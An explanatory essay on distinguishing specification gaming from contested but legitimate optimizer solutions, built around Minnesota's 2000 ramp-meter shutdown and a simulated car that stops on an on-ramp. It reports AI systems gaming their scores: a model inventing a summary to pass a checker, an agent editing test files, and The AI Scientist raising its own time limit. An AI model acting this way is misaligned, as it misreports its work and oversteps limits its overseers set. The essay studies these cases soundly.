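# Telling specification gaming apart from legitimate but contested optimizer solutions

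## What specification gaming is, and why some cases are disputed

An optimizer is any process that searches for the solution with the highest score, whether it trains a robot or draws up a timetable. Specification gaming occurs when the optimizer finds a solution that scores well but doesn't serve the intended purpose. Many cases are so clear that nobody disputes them, but informed people disagree about others. Two examples from road traffic show why.

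A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a highway on-ramp. It holds arriving cars at a red light and releases them one or two at a time, so that they don't enter the highway in a bunch and cause stop-and-go waves. The US Federal Highway Administration says these signals reduce congestion on the highway as a whole, but vehicles have to wait on the ramp, as a Texas A&M summary for planners notes.

Researchers trained a simulated self-driving car to merge from an on-ramp into highway traffic, and scored it by the average speed of all the cars. The car learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. This raised the average because traffic already on the highway kept moving at high speed, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never reached the highway. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on how to define reward hacking, includes this among its five test cases.

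The ramp meter and the stopped simulated car both hold some drivers back so that others can move, yet traffic engineers call the meter good management and AI researchers call the stopped car a hack. One difference is that the meter eventually turns green, while the simulated car never moves. But a signal that released one car an hour would be much like the stopped car, and it is hard to say how long a wait has to be before it counts as hacking. Another difference is that a highway agency chose the meter knowing its drawbacks, whereas nobody chose the stopped car. A third, perhaps the one that matters, is that the meter improves travel and the stopped car improves only a number. Each difference suggests a separate test for specification gaming, and the tests may disagree about the same case.

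### The flipped Lego brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines the arm's next action. The optimizer is the training algorithm.

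Rewarding the arm only for a finished stack failed because random movements almost never stack two bricks. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for earlier steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it. In the published version, the brick counted as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because the researchers reasoned that only an arm holding the brick could get it there. An earlier draft of the reward increased with the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised that face without stacking anything. Another draft produced an arm that held on to its brick instead of stacking it, since letting go would have ended the grasping reward. With better rewards and starting positions, the final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent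 of 1,000 trials.

The proxy reward is the score that the optimizer actually receives, and most training relies on one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automated tests stands in for working code. The true reward is what the researchers want. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes it as a hypothetical reward function that one would be happy to optimize. People disagree about the true reward for highways, unlike the one for Lego bricks, because someone has to decide how much a minute on the ramp counts against a minute on the mainline, the through lanes of the highway.

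Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, turned the two rewards into the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J_proxy(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) for its total true reward. A proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies π and π′,

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π).

Under this condition, a gain in proxy reward never comes with a loss in true reward. The faulty Lego reward fails it. Suppose a clumsy policy stacks the bricks once in fifty attempts and otherwise gets no reward. Counting one reward per attempt, it averages 0.02 on the proxy. A policy that flips the brick every time averages 0.25 but never stacks anything, so it scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

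The definition is exact, but applying it requires specifying the true reward first. Two people who disagree about the true reward can apply the same inequality correctly to the same policy and reach opposite verdicts.

### A spectrum without a ruler

Researchers in 2026 still cite the informal definition in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers is doing the same thing. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples from AI, including the flipped brick.

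They also point out that the flipped brick is a good result if the aim is to test a learning algorithm, because finding an unexpected route to a high score shows that the algorithm works. The flip is a failure only for someone who wants stacked bricks, and then the fault lies in how people specified the task. Under a correct specification, the same inventiveness produced Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues put the brick and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum of surprising solutions. They write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between" the solutions along it.

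Cases at the ends of this spectrum are easy because anyone can check the result, such as whether one brick is on top of the other or whether the game was won. Cases in the middle are harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system whose objective is to satisfy its users. It can do so by giving useful directions or by nudging people to choose destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear line between the two. The spectrum doesn't help much here because it ranks cases by how correct the specification was. Placing the navigation system on it would require already knowing whether user satisfaction was the right goal, which is what people would disagree about.

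### Two uses of "reward hacking"

Many authors use "reward hacking" as a synonym for specification gaming. But *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two situations that the phrase has covered since large language models arrived.

In one kind of specification gaming, a flawed reward during training strengthens behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Examples include the flipped brick and a chatbot that learns to flatter because the system that scored its answers gave flattery higher scores than the developers intended.

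In the other, a trained model cheats on a task that someone describes to it in a prompt. For example, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of small tasks, left one task file empty, and explained that a program would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read the checking program, and invented a summary in the required format that would pass the check. The model was not being trained at the time, so it received no reward in the technical sense.

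A model that earned reward by cheating in training is likely to cheat afterwards, but the two can also occur separately. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it cheat on tasks even if no faulty reward ever reinforced cheating, and in that case repairing the reward would not help.

A training reward is supposed to serve the developers' intention, and a prompt expresses the user's, so whose intention counts in a disputed case depends on which of the two the model may have gamed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and is unintended by the developers *or* users. That is sensible for their experiments, but it doesn't settle cases where the two want different things, such as when a user likes flattery that the developers don't want.

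Neither use of the term requires the system to want reward, so one can call the stopped car a hack without assuming it had a motive. Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that the observed cases are almost always models finding unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into their code, rather than pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

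### Flawed scores and missing rules

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes that Krakovna co-authored, divides cases differently, by whether the score was flawed or the environment had too few constraints. When the score is flawed, the agent follows the rules but is rewarded for the wrong thing, so the researchers have to change what they reward. In an under-constrained environment, the score may be reasonable, but a bug or an unstated rule lets the agent skip the challenge, so researchers usually fix the environment.

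Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between a flawed score and a flawed environment fuzzy because the score and the rules jointly specify a task, and a designer can often fix the same flaw by changing either one. In one of their cases, researchers wanted agents to learn to win small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their troops. Control then passed to the game's built-in program, which fought fairly well, and the rewards rose. The researchers changed the area's boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flaw in the environment. They note that it would count as a flawed score if the researchers had reduced the agents' reward instead. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiding team picked up a wall and ran away behind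 it forever. The researchers changed both the environment and the score by enclosing the plain and adding a penalty for leaving it.

The label therefore depends on which repair a team chooses, so two teams could give the same behaviour different labels. With the stopped car, one team could score commute times instead of average speed, while another could forbid cars to stop on ramps. More important for disputed cases, the division applies only once people agree that something needs repair, and nobody proposed changing the rules of Go after Move 37.

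Researchers who have to count instances of gaming avoid this problem by defining it in advance. Biddulph and Carroll wrote down exactly what would count as a hack in each of their test settings. Two people who labelled examples using the same written instructions agreed 93 percent of the time, which is good evidence that people can apply a definition consistently but doesn't show that they would have chosen the same one. Some cases remain hard to classify even with a definition. The auditors for *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, counted an exploit only when the agent's own commands showed its purpose, and they still set aside eleven borderline cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe a coding agent that edits the test file for an ambiguously worded problem so that every correct answer passes. Tampering with tests is a standard example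 of a hack, but they concede that this edit could be harmless or even welcome.

### Three objections to a surprising solution

When an expert calls a solution a "hack", it helps to ask what they object to, because the word covers at least three different complaints and each needs a different reply.

One complaint is that the solution will not work. This is a factual dispute about what the solution will cause, so evidence can in principle settle it. David Silver, who helped to build AlphaGo, recalls that when Move 37 appeared, Go players thought the human operator might have made a mistake. The rest of the game showed that the move was good. Outside games, the evidence can be slow or expensive to get, but everyone at least knows what evidence would settle the dispute.

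An expert may instead grant that the solution works but object that it harms the wrong people or sacrifices the wrong things. This is a value disagreement, a dispute about how much each effect or affected person should count, and it can remain when everyone accepts the same facts. Dharna and colleagues report an unusually clear example from Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, often played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak and depended on France not attacking. Most French players did not attack, and the results were very good. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a sister program, accepts this and suspects that experienced players could raise their average by copying the opening. Zijlstra still won't play it in full, finding it "uncomfortably committal", and hates the idea of throwing away a game that was otherwise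 going well. More games would not change that, because Zijlstra gives a bad loss more weight than an average does.

In Diplomacy, the player who takes the risk also bears the loss, but the drivers who wait at a highway meter are not always the ones who gain from it, so someone has to decide how to weigh one group against the other. Writing about AI in general, Dharna and colleagues say that choosing whose values should govern a system is not purely a technical matter. They want affected people to have a say, for instance by voting, but admit that it is still unclear how to combine conflicting preferences or protect minorities from a majority.

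The remaining complaint is that the optimizer had no authority to choose the solution, even if it was a good one. The AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up as papers, had a two-hour limit on each experiment. In one case, when its experiments ran over, it edited the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. Only its developers had the right to change the limit, even if four hours was sensible and they might have granted it on request. This objection is much weaker against a ramp meter, even from a driver who thinks the wait is unfair, because a public agency installs the meter and can switch it off.

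People can raise all three complaints about the same solution, and they shift between them. A driver who resents waiting at a ramp meter may find it easier to argue that meters don't work than that the wait is unfair, and someone who calls a solution a "hack" could mean any of the three. The cases that follow, from Minnesota's ramp meters to a computed timetable for Boston's schools, differ in which complaints they provoke.

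## Ramp metering in Minnesota

In autumn 2000, Minnesota switched off all roughly 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and St. Paul because its legislature wanted to know whether they worked. The experiment lasted almost eight weeks and produced good evidence about the meters' effect on traffic. The results favoured metering, but the state cut it back because many drivers still thought the waits were too long.

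### Why holding cars back can help

Cars usually reach a highway in platoons, close groups like those that form at a traffic light. When a platoon merges all at once, drivers in the nearest lane brake or change lanes to make room, and the drivers behind them brake in turn. *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), a report on the shutdown by the consulting firm Cambridge Systematics, explains that on a highway already near capacity, this disruption produces stop-and-go traffic, which can lead to rear-end and sideswipe crashes. A ramp meter spaces the cars out so that each driver can merge into a separate gap.

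Preventing a breakdown also preserves the road's capacity. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali, 2026) describes a "capacity drop" that occurs when too many cars merge at once. Speed falls suddenly, as does the number of cars per hour the road can carry, and free-flowing traffic is then hard to restore.

Suppose a bottleneck can pass 6,000 cars an hour while traffic flows freely but only 5,500 once it is congested, and 6,200 cars arrive within an hour. Without ramp meters, traffic becomes congested and about 700 cars are still queuing at the end of the hour. If meters hold the flow at 6,000, only 200 cars are left waiting, but all of them are on ramps.

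Without a capacity drop, the meters in this example would only move the queue. In *Metering Motoring*, on streets.mn, the transport researcher David Levinson describes moving delay from the freeway to the ramp as the primary effect of metering. An evaluation of any real system therefore needs to measure both how much delay it removes and how much it shifts to other people.

### The ALINEA rule and its limits

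Early meters released cars at fixed rates based on past traffic, which could not adapt to an unusual day. Around 1990, Markos Papageorgiou and colleagues introduced ALINEA, a feedback rule that adjusts the rate to current conditions. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, give it as

q[k] = q[k−1] + K × (ô − o[k]).

Here q[k] is the number of cars per hour that the ramp may release in control cycle k, and q[k−1] is the rate in the previous cycle. The measured occupancy, o[k], is the share of time that a car is over a mainline detector, which is a proxy for traffic density. The target occupancy is ô, and K determines how strongly the meter reacts to a gap between measured and target occupancy.

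Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a ramp has been releasing 900 cars an hour, or one every four seconds. The target occupancy is 20 percent, the detector measures 23 percent, and K is 70 cars an hour per percentage point. The new rate is 900 + 70 × (20 − 23) = 690 cars an hour, about one every five seconds. If occupancy then falls to 18 percent, the next rate is 690 + 70 × (20 − 18) = 830 cars an hour.

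This formula does not include the number of cars on the ramp or how long they have been there. If the mainline stayed dense, the formula alone would keep lowering the release rate while the queue grew back into the city streets. Engineers therefore add a minimum release rate and a queue override, which speeds up the meter or turns it off when waiting cars are about to block the street behind them. Some agencies also set a maximum wait.

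These limits can override the formula. If 40 cars are waiting and nobody may wait more than four minutes, the meter has to release at least ten cars a minute, or 600 an hour. If ALINEA gives a rate of 500, the meter still releases 600, and the mainline receives 100 more cars an hour than the formula would allow. Calculating this minimum requires a good estimate of the queue. Minnesota's Local Road Research Board (LRRB) reported on improved settings for a later Twin Cities control program and attributed much of the reduction in ramp delay to more accurate queue estimates, which made the minimum release rate more effective.

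The maximum wait in that program was four minutes. In the 1990s, Minnesota drivers had no such guarantee.

### How the legislature came to switch off the meters

Minnesota's Department of Transportation first tested ramp meters in 1969 and expanded them most in the 1990s, when new lanes had become expensive and politically difficult. Levinson writes that by the end of that decade some drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes at a ramp. In 1999, the department's chief ramp-meter engineer told a Minneapolis newspaper that he "would encourage" drivers with no faster route "to change jobs or change houses". He also said that Edina, an inner suburb, needed to build some arterials, the larger city streets that could carry local trips.

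According to Levinson, the engineers did not consider ramp delay an important measure. They reasoned that if meters let more cars use the freeway at higher speeds, fewer people would be on slower roads, so total delay had to be lower. So they were using freeway speed and flow as a proxy for what travellers wanted. The proxy was reasonable, but it left out time spent waiting on the ramp, just as the stopped car's score leaves out the people stuck behind it.

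State Senator Dick Day campaigned against the meters with a package called "Freedom to Drive", which would have shut them all off. The department responded by commissioning three university studies that used simulations and existing data while the meters kept running. In May 2000 the legislature required an actual shutdown. Many of the department's ramp engineers took no part in the shutdown study, nor did the university researchers the department had funded. This account comes from someone close to the dispute, since Levinson was at that university and researched the meters with department funding.

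Day represented Owatonna, a rural community outside the metered area. People who drive in from that far away were not obviously harmed by ramp meters, as the results would show. The name of the package suggests an objection to the state holding drivers back at all, which is closer to a complaint about authority than about traffic.

### What happened without meters

Cambridge Systematics collected data with the meters running from September 11 to October 15, 2000. From October 16 until December 8, the department kept every meter on flashing yellow, which lets cars pass without stopping. Traffic cameras, message signs and crash response continued as usual, so that the meters were the only part of the system to change. The consultants measured traffic on four freeway corridors and on several parallel streets. They excluded the first week of the shutdown to give drivers time to adjust.

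Without meters, freeway travel times rose by 22 percent, or about 2.5 minutes on test segments that averaged nine miles. The freeways carried 9 percent fewer vehicles, and the total distance vehicles traveled on the mainline at peak times fell by 14 percent. These declines are what one would expect if breakdowns in traffic flow reduce capacity. The consultants did not find the missing cars on the parallel streets they monitored. Some drivers left earlier, and others probably used streets outside the study or stayed at home.

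With the meters off, drivers saved time on the ramps, where they had waited an average of 2.3 minutes in the peak period. Ramp times also became more predictable, as their typical variation fell from almost two minutes to six seconds.

The crash counts needed a seasonal adjustment because the shutdown ran into November, when evenings are darker and roads are worse. Peak-period crashes on metered freeways rose from 261 to 476, an increase of 82 percent. But crashes had also risen between the same two parts of autumn in 1998 and 1999, from an average of 236 to 341, while the meters were running. Applying that seasonal increase to the 261 crashes gives 377, and 476 is 26 percent more than 377. This correction is uncertain because it relies on only two earlier years, and one bad November could shift it. But the Minnesota figure is broadly consistent with eight studies from other places, which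 found that metering reduced crashes by 32 percent on average.

Traffic got slower and less safe during the shutdown, which was strong evidence against the claim that meters do nothing. But it kept moving, so the result also counted against the engineers' prediction that a shutdown would be "catastrophic".

### What the benefits were worth

To evaluate the whole system, Cambridge Systematics extended the results from the four corridors to all metered freeways and assigned a dollar value to each effect. It valued an hour of a person's time at $9.85, a gallon of fuel at $1.45, and a crash at anywhere from $6,789 for property damage alone to nearly $1.2 million for a death.

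| Effect of metering | Change per year | Value (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 25,121 hours saved | 0.25 |
| Reliability | 2.58 million hours of unexpected delay avoided | 25.4 |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | 18.2 |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | 4.1 |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −8.0 |
| Total | | 40.0 |

The meters cost about $2.6 million a year, so the benefits were more than 15 times the cost. But someone who thinks that meters exist to save drivers time and fuel, and counts only those two rows, would get a loss of about $7.7 million a year (0.25 − 8.0) from the same measurements and prices.

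Part of this disagreement is factual. The fuel estimate assumed that cars travel at constant speeds, so the faster traffic with meters appeared to burn more fuel. It left out the fuel that meters save by reducing repeated braking and accelerating in congestion. Studies in four other areas found that metering saved 6 to 13 percent of fuel. A better measurement in Minnesota might have shown a smaller loss or a gain.

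The travel-time row is just as sensitive to small errors. In an average corridor during one peak period, drivers saved 590 hours on the mainline and lost 516 on the ramps. Cambridge Systematics estimated ramp delay at 70.5 person-hours a day per metered ramp, or about 30,000 hours a day across 430 ramps. The net saving for the entire system was only about 100 hours a day, so an error of half a percent in the ramp figure could turn it into a loss. The consultants thought they had underestimated the saving, because many people drove farther than the test segments and gained more. Still, on average travel time, there was a good case that the meters mainly moved delay from the mainline to the ramps.

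Most of the $40 million comes from reliability instead. Someone who has to pick up a child from day care must plan for the worst likely trip as well as the average one, and so has to leave early if trip times vary a lot. Cambridge Systematics measured this variation by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, and priced an hour of it like an hour of ordinary travel. It noted that, based on the literature, the price could be up to three times as high. Tripling the price would raise the yearly total to about $91 million.

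Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, studied the same shutdown on several freeways and valued the reduction in variability at about 37 percent of the reduction in average travel time. In the table above, the reduction in variability is worth about a hundred times the reduction in average travel time. The two figures come from different methods and different sets of roads, so one can't simply replace the other, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the table's largest benefit is.

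The crash row also assumes that ramp metering prevents 5.6 fatal crashes a year, worth $6.6 million, although no fatal crash occurred in either study period. The consultants had applied a general reduction in crashes to the usual number of deaths. That is a defensible way to estimate a rare event, and the total would still be $33 million without those crashes. The total turns negative only if one leaves out most of the reliability benefit and most of the crash benefit. Traffic measurements cannot show that a driver is wrong to care mainly about time and fuel, but a public agency would struggle to justify ignoring a thousand crashes a year.

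### Who waits and who gains

A total of $40 million can still hide losses for particular drivers. The averages from the study allow a rough estimate of who they were. Metering saved 2.5 minutes over nine miles, or 0.28 minutes per mile, and cost 2.3 minutes at the ramp. A driver breaks even when

0.28 × miles driven = 2.3,

which is at about eight miles. Someone who enters at a metered ramp and drives three miles saves less than a minute on the freeway and arrives about a minute and a half later than without meters. Someone who drives 20 miles arrives more than three minutes earlier.

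The average freeway trip in the test corridors took 20 to 24 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for the nine-mile segments, so a typical driver was past the break-even point. Also, 46 percent of peak travellers did not normally encounter a working meter, because their trips began outside the metered area, their meter was flashing yellow, or they used a bypass lane for carpools and buses. They benefited from the first mile because other drivers waited at the meters.

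The break-even distance also depended heavily on the road. On southbound I-494 in the morning, the average speed was 54.1 miles an hour with meters and 42.7 without. The meters added about 168 seconds on the ramp, so the break-even distance was between nine and ten miles. On northbound I-35W in the morning, meters raised the average speed only from 50.7 to 52.7 miles an hour and added about 185 seconds on the ramp. A driver would have had to travel almost 70 miles to make up for the wait, far beyond the end of the corridor. In surveys during the shutdown, I-494 users thought their trips had become longer, while I-35W users thought theirs had become shorter. A driver on I-35W who said that the meters wasted time was probably right about that trip, even though the system-wide results were favourable.

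Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, found the same pattern in afternoon traffic on Highway 169, which runs between suburbs west of Minneapolis. Trips of more than three exits benefited from metering, and trips of three exits or fewer took longer. They also found that even where metering speeds up the freeway, it may not shorten a whole trip once ramp delay is included.

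Short trips and long trips tend to start in different places. Cambridge Systematics says metering may disadvantage people who live near city centres and people making short trips with no alternative route, and that it may encourage longer trips. During the shutdown, drivers who started furthest from the urban core were the most likely to say that traffic had got worse and the least willing to leave the meters off. The chief engineer's remark that Edina should build more streets was politically charged because metering made residents of inner suburbs wait so that people from further out could drive past them more quickly.

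One could defend ramp metering by arguing that long-distance commuters have more to lose from congestion, or that drivers who use the freeway for only two exits could most easily take another route. One could also object that people who chose to live close to work should not have to wait longer for the benefit of those who didn't. Traffic data can show how many minutes of delay metering shifts from one group to the other, but can't be used to settle which argument is right.

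Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh (2004), in *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters*, modelled freeway traffic mathematically and found that the most efficient way to control ramps was also the least equitable. A likely reason is that holding a car at a ramp just before a bottleneck relieves it directly, while many of the cars held further back would have left the freeway before reaching it. An optimizer that minimizes total travel time will therefore tend to concentrate the waiting at a few ramps.

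Zhang and Levinson, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, propose minimizing weighted travel time instead, which under certain assumptions means that ramp delay isn't counted in proportion to its length. Suppose that either one driver waits ten minutes or ten drivers wait one minute each. The total is ten minutes either way, but if each wait is squared, the single long wait scores 100 and the ten short ones score 10 together, so an optimizer will spread the waiting out. Squaring is only one option. A steeper or flatter curve would lead to a different schedule, and choosing the curve requires someone to decide how bad a long wait is.

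### Shorter waits and slower highways

Before the shutdown, 24 percent of a random sample of Twin Cities travellers wanted to keep the meters as they were, 55 percent wanted to modify them and 21 percent wanted to shut them down permanently. During the shutdown, 8 percent wanted to keep them as they were, 69 percent wanted to modify them and 23 percent wanted a permanent shutdown. Each sample had only about 250 people, so the small rise in support for a permanent shutdown means little, but the fall in support for keeping the meters as they were is too large to be chance.

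Cambridge Systematics suggests that this happened, even though traffic had become worse, because people had seen the freeways work reasonably well without the waits. Waiting at a red light is also more noticeable than losing a few seconds on each mile. Drivers typically reported waits of five or six minutes, which matched the busiest hour but was about twice the average for the whole peak period. People who wanted to modify the system were not rejecting metering. During the shutdown, about half of the suggested changes were to have fewer meters or to use them only in congested areas.

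The answers again varied with commute length. More than 90 percent of corridor drivers with commutes under 25 minutes opposed a return to the old system, while those with commutes over 45 minutes were much more likely to want it back. Support for the old system rose from 13 to 17 percent on I-494, where metering had made a large difference to speed, but fell in the other three corridors.

The consultants concluded that metering was a good investment but recommended that the department change it to balance efficiency against safety and "public consensus regarding queue length at meters". When metering resumed in December, some meters stayed off, and the rest ran for no more than four hours a day and released cars faster. The department later limited waits to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways, and required that queues not back up onto neighbouring roads.

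A follow-up report, Cambridge Systematics' *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation*, found that under the lighter metering, the crash rate in the first seven months of 2001 was 15 percent higher than in the same months of the previous three years. Freeway speeds were 5 to 10 percent lower than in 2000, and freeway volumes were 5 percent lower than in autumn 2000. Other things may have changed between those years, so one can't attribute all of these differences to the lighter metering, but they are in the same direction as the changes during the shutdown.

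Public opinion of ramp metering improved somewhat. In 2001, 26 percent of commuters wanted to keep the system as it was, 60 percent wanted to modify it and 14 percent wanted to shut it down. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), a summary of the follow-up, attributes the fall in support for a shutdown to the limits on waiting. The share who wanted no change was close to the 24 percent before the shutdown, but in 2001 they were endorsing a much milder system.

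The new system was worse by the measures the engineers had used in the 1990s. If those measures were the true reward, public pressure had led the department to give up a better solution. But if a wait of 20 minutes is unacceptable in itself, the old system was scoring well on an incomplete objective, and the new limits corrected that objective. Levinson's impression is that residents were happier with the result, although the department's staff were not and Day was not entirely satisfied.

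### How current controllers write the trade-off down

Newer control programs put some of these choices into their formulas, where other people can at least see and dispute them. In C-EQ-ALINEA, Riehl and colleagues keep the ALINEA rule and add a term that pulls each ramp's release rate towards the rates at its neighbours:

K_c × (weighted average rate of neighbouring ramps − this ramp's own rate).

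Nearer neighbours count more in the average. If K_c is 0.1 and this ramp releases 600 cars an hour while its neighbours average 800, the extra term adds 20 cars an hour. A larger K_c spreads the burden more evenly, even when mainline conditions favour holding cars at one ramp.

The researchers tested the controller in a simulation of the ring road around Amsterdam, which has 20 on-ramps, and used four measures of fairness: the average delay across ramps, how unequal the delays were, the delay on the worst ramp, and an average that gave busier ramps more weight. In its best setting, with three neighbours on each side, the controller beat ordinary ALINEA on all four. Average delay fell from 179 to 125 seconds, and delay on the worst ramp fell from 330 to 259 seconds.

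In another setting, with one neighbour on each side and a different way of weighting distance, the four measures gave conflicting results. Delay on the worst ramp was 283 seconds, still shorter than under ALINEA, but average delay was longer, and delays were more unequal than with no metering. Someone who cares most about the worst-off drivers would prefer this setting to ALINEA, but someone who cares about equality would reject it.

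The best setting also has a problem. About 9 percent fewer cars entered the simulated network than with no control, around 40,800 compared with 45,000. Riehl and colleagues regard throughput as preserved because almost every car that entered also arrived. But the simulator counts a car as departed only once it has entered the network, so a car still waiting outside may add nothing to the measured delay. Part of the improvement could therefore have the same cause as the stopped car's high score. Riehl and colleagues acknowledge that their controller ignores the limited space on real ramps. An independent count of the cars left outside would show how much of the gain is real.

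Mehamlia and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used reinforcement learning to train a meter on a simulated highway with one on-ramp. Their reward at each step is

The ramp metering score is 1.5 times merge speed, plus upstream speed, plus 0.5 times downstream speed, minus 2 times merge occupancy, minus upstream occupancy, minus queue length, minus 20 times the spillback penalty.

Speeds are fractions of free-flow speed, and queue length is a fraction of the space on the ramp, so the weights determine how much queueing a gain in speed can offset. Raising the speed at the merge by 20 percent of free-flow speed adds 0.3 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for filling another 30 percent of the ramp with waiting cars. This trade-off changes abruptly when the ramp is 90 percent full, because the spillback penalty then starts to rise from 0 towards 1. Filling another 1 percent of the ramp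 lowers the reward by 0.01 below that point and by about 2 above it.

These weights protect the street behind the ramp far more than the drivers waiting on the ramp. The reward has no term for how long any one driver has waited, so two queues of equal length receive the same penalty even if one moves quickly and the other barely moves. A waiting limit like Minnesota's four minutes would need an additional term or a separate rule.

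Across 50 simulated hours, the trained controller cut total travel time by 11.4 percent compared with ALINEA and reduced the average time that the ramp queue spilled back from 456 seconds to 69. With no meter there was almost no spillback, but total travel time was by far the highest. The closest competitor was a version of the same controller that received only summary traffic data, not the positions of individual cars. It had 44 seconds of spillback, but total travel time was almost 1 percent higher, or about 53 minutes per simulated hour across all drivers. Choosing between these two controllers means deciding whether saving those 53 minutes matters more than avoiding another 25 seconds of cars backing up into a city street.

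## A simulated car that blocks the on-ramp

The car that stopped on the ramp was rewarded only for the average speed of all the cars. A reward with separate terms for speeds and queues would at least have shown how much waiting its designers would accept for a gain in speed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, chose the simpler reward knowing it was flawed, because they wanted to see what a stronger optimizer would do with it. Other researchers have since used the case as a benchmark, for example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

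### Small networks merged, larger ones stopped

Most cars in the simulation follow a standard model of human driving. They go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. A neural network drives a few cars that start on the on-ramp. It receives their positions and speeds, and those of the cars directly ahead and behind, and controls how hard each of its cars accelerates or brakes. Its input doesn't describe the highway as a whole.

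Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to maximise average speed, the proxy reward. They then scored the networks' behaviour with a true reward that favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration. The smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp permanently, which raised average speed but made the average commute much longer.

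A hypothetical example shows how stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 slow to 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 drive at 25 metres per second, and the average is 500 ÷ 21, or about 23.8, including the stopped car's speed of zero. The stopped car lowers the average by the same amount however long it waits.

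Commute time includes the time the ramp car spends waiting. On a one-kilometre road, each of the 21 cars takes 50 seconds if the ramp car merges, for a total of 1,050 seconds. If the ramp car waits for the others to pass, each car drives for only 40 seconds, so the total is 840 seconds plus the wait. Holding the car back therefore shortens the total if the wait is less than 210 seconds. A good ramp meter keeps waits below that limit. The trained car waited far longer because its reward did not depend on how long it waited.

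The switch came abruptly as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition, and it worried them because a trend measured on smaller networks would not have predicted it. They also found that giving networks of the same size finer control over acceleration left average speed about the same but made the true reward worse.

All the networks, including the larger ones, were tiny by present standards. The well-behaved network they used as a reference for this task had a single hidden layer of four units. Only five of the nine flawed rewards they tested across four simulations led to a lower true reward, four of them abruptly.

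### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds, and their traffic experiments include all of them.

| Kind of error | Traffic version | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
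| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |

A reward has the wrong weights when it includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions. If people want both short commutes and low emissions, for example, a reward that barely penalizes hard acceleration will produce too much exhaust. This label does little to settle a disputed case, because calling one set of weights wrong assumes that somebody already has the right ones. A Minnesota driver who hated waiting at a red light could have accused the engineers of using the wrong weights, and the engineers could have said the same of the driver.

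Errors of scope are easier to expose. If a city measures speed only on its highways because measuring it everywhere is expensive, it might push congestion onto local streets, but counting the cars there would reveal the problem. Minnesota's engineers made a similar error in the 1990s when they treated ramp delay as unimportant, and measurements during the shutdown showed how much delay there was.

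The car blocks the ramp because the reward uses the wrong concept, average speed instead of commute time. Both sound like measures of congestion, but speed is only useful to a driver as a means of arriving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage even a small reward for the means can do. In its example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and afterwards it spends a long time back at the start. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, a round trip takes about 100 steps, and the designer adds a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state, then completing the trip earns about 1 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so an optimizer will stay there. Rewarding average speed is a more extreme version of this mistake, since it leaves out the end altogether.

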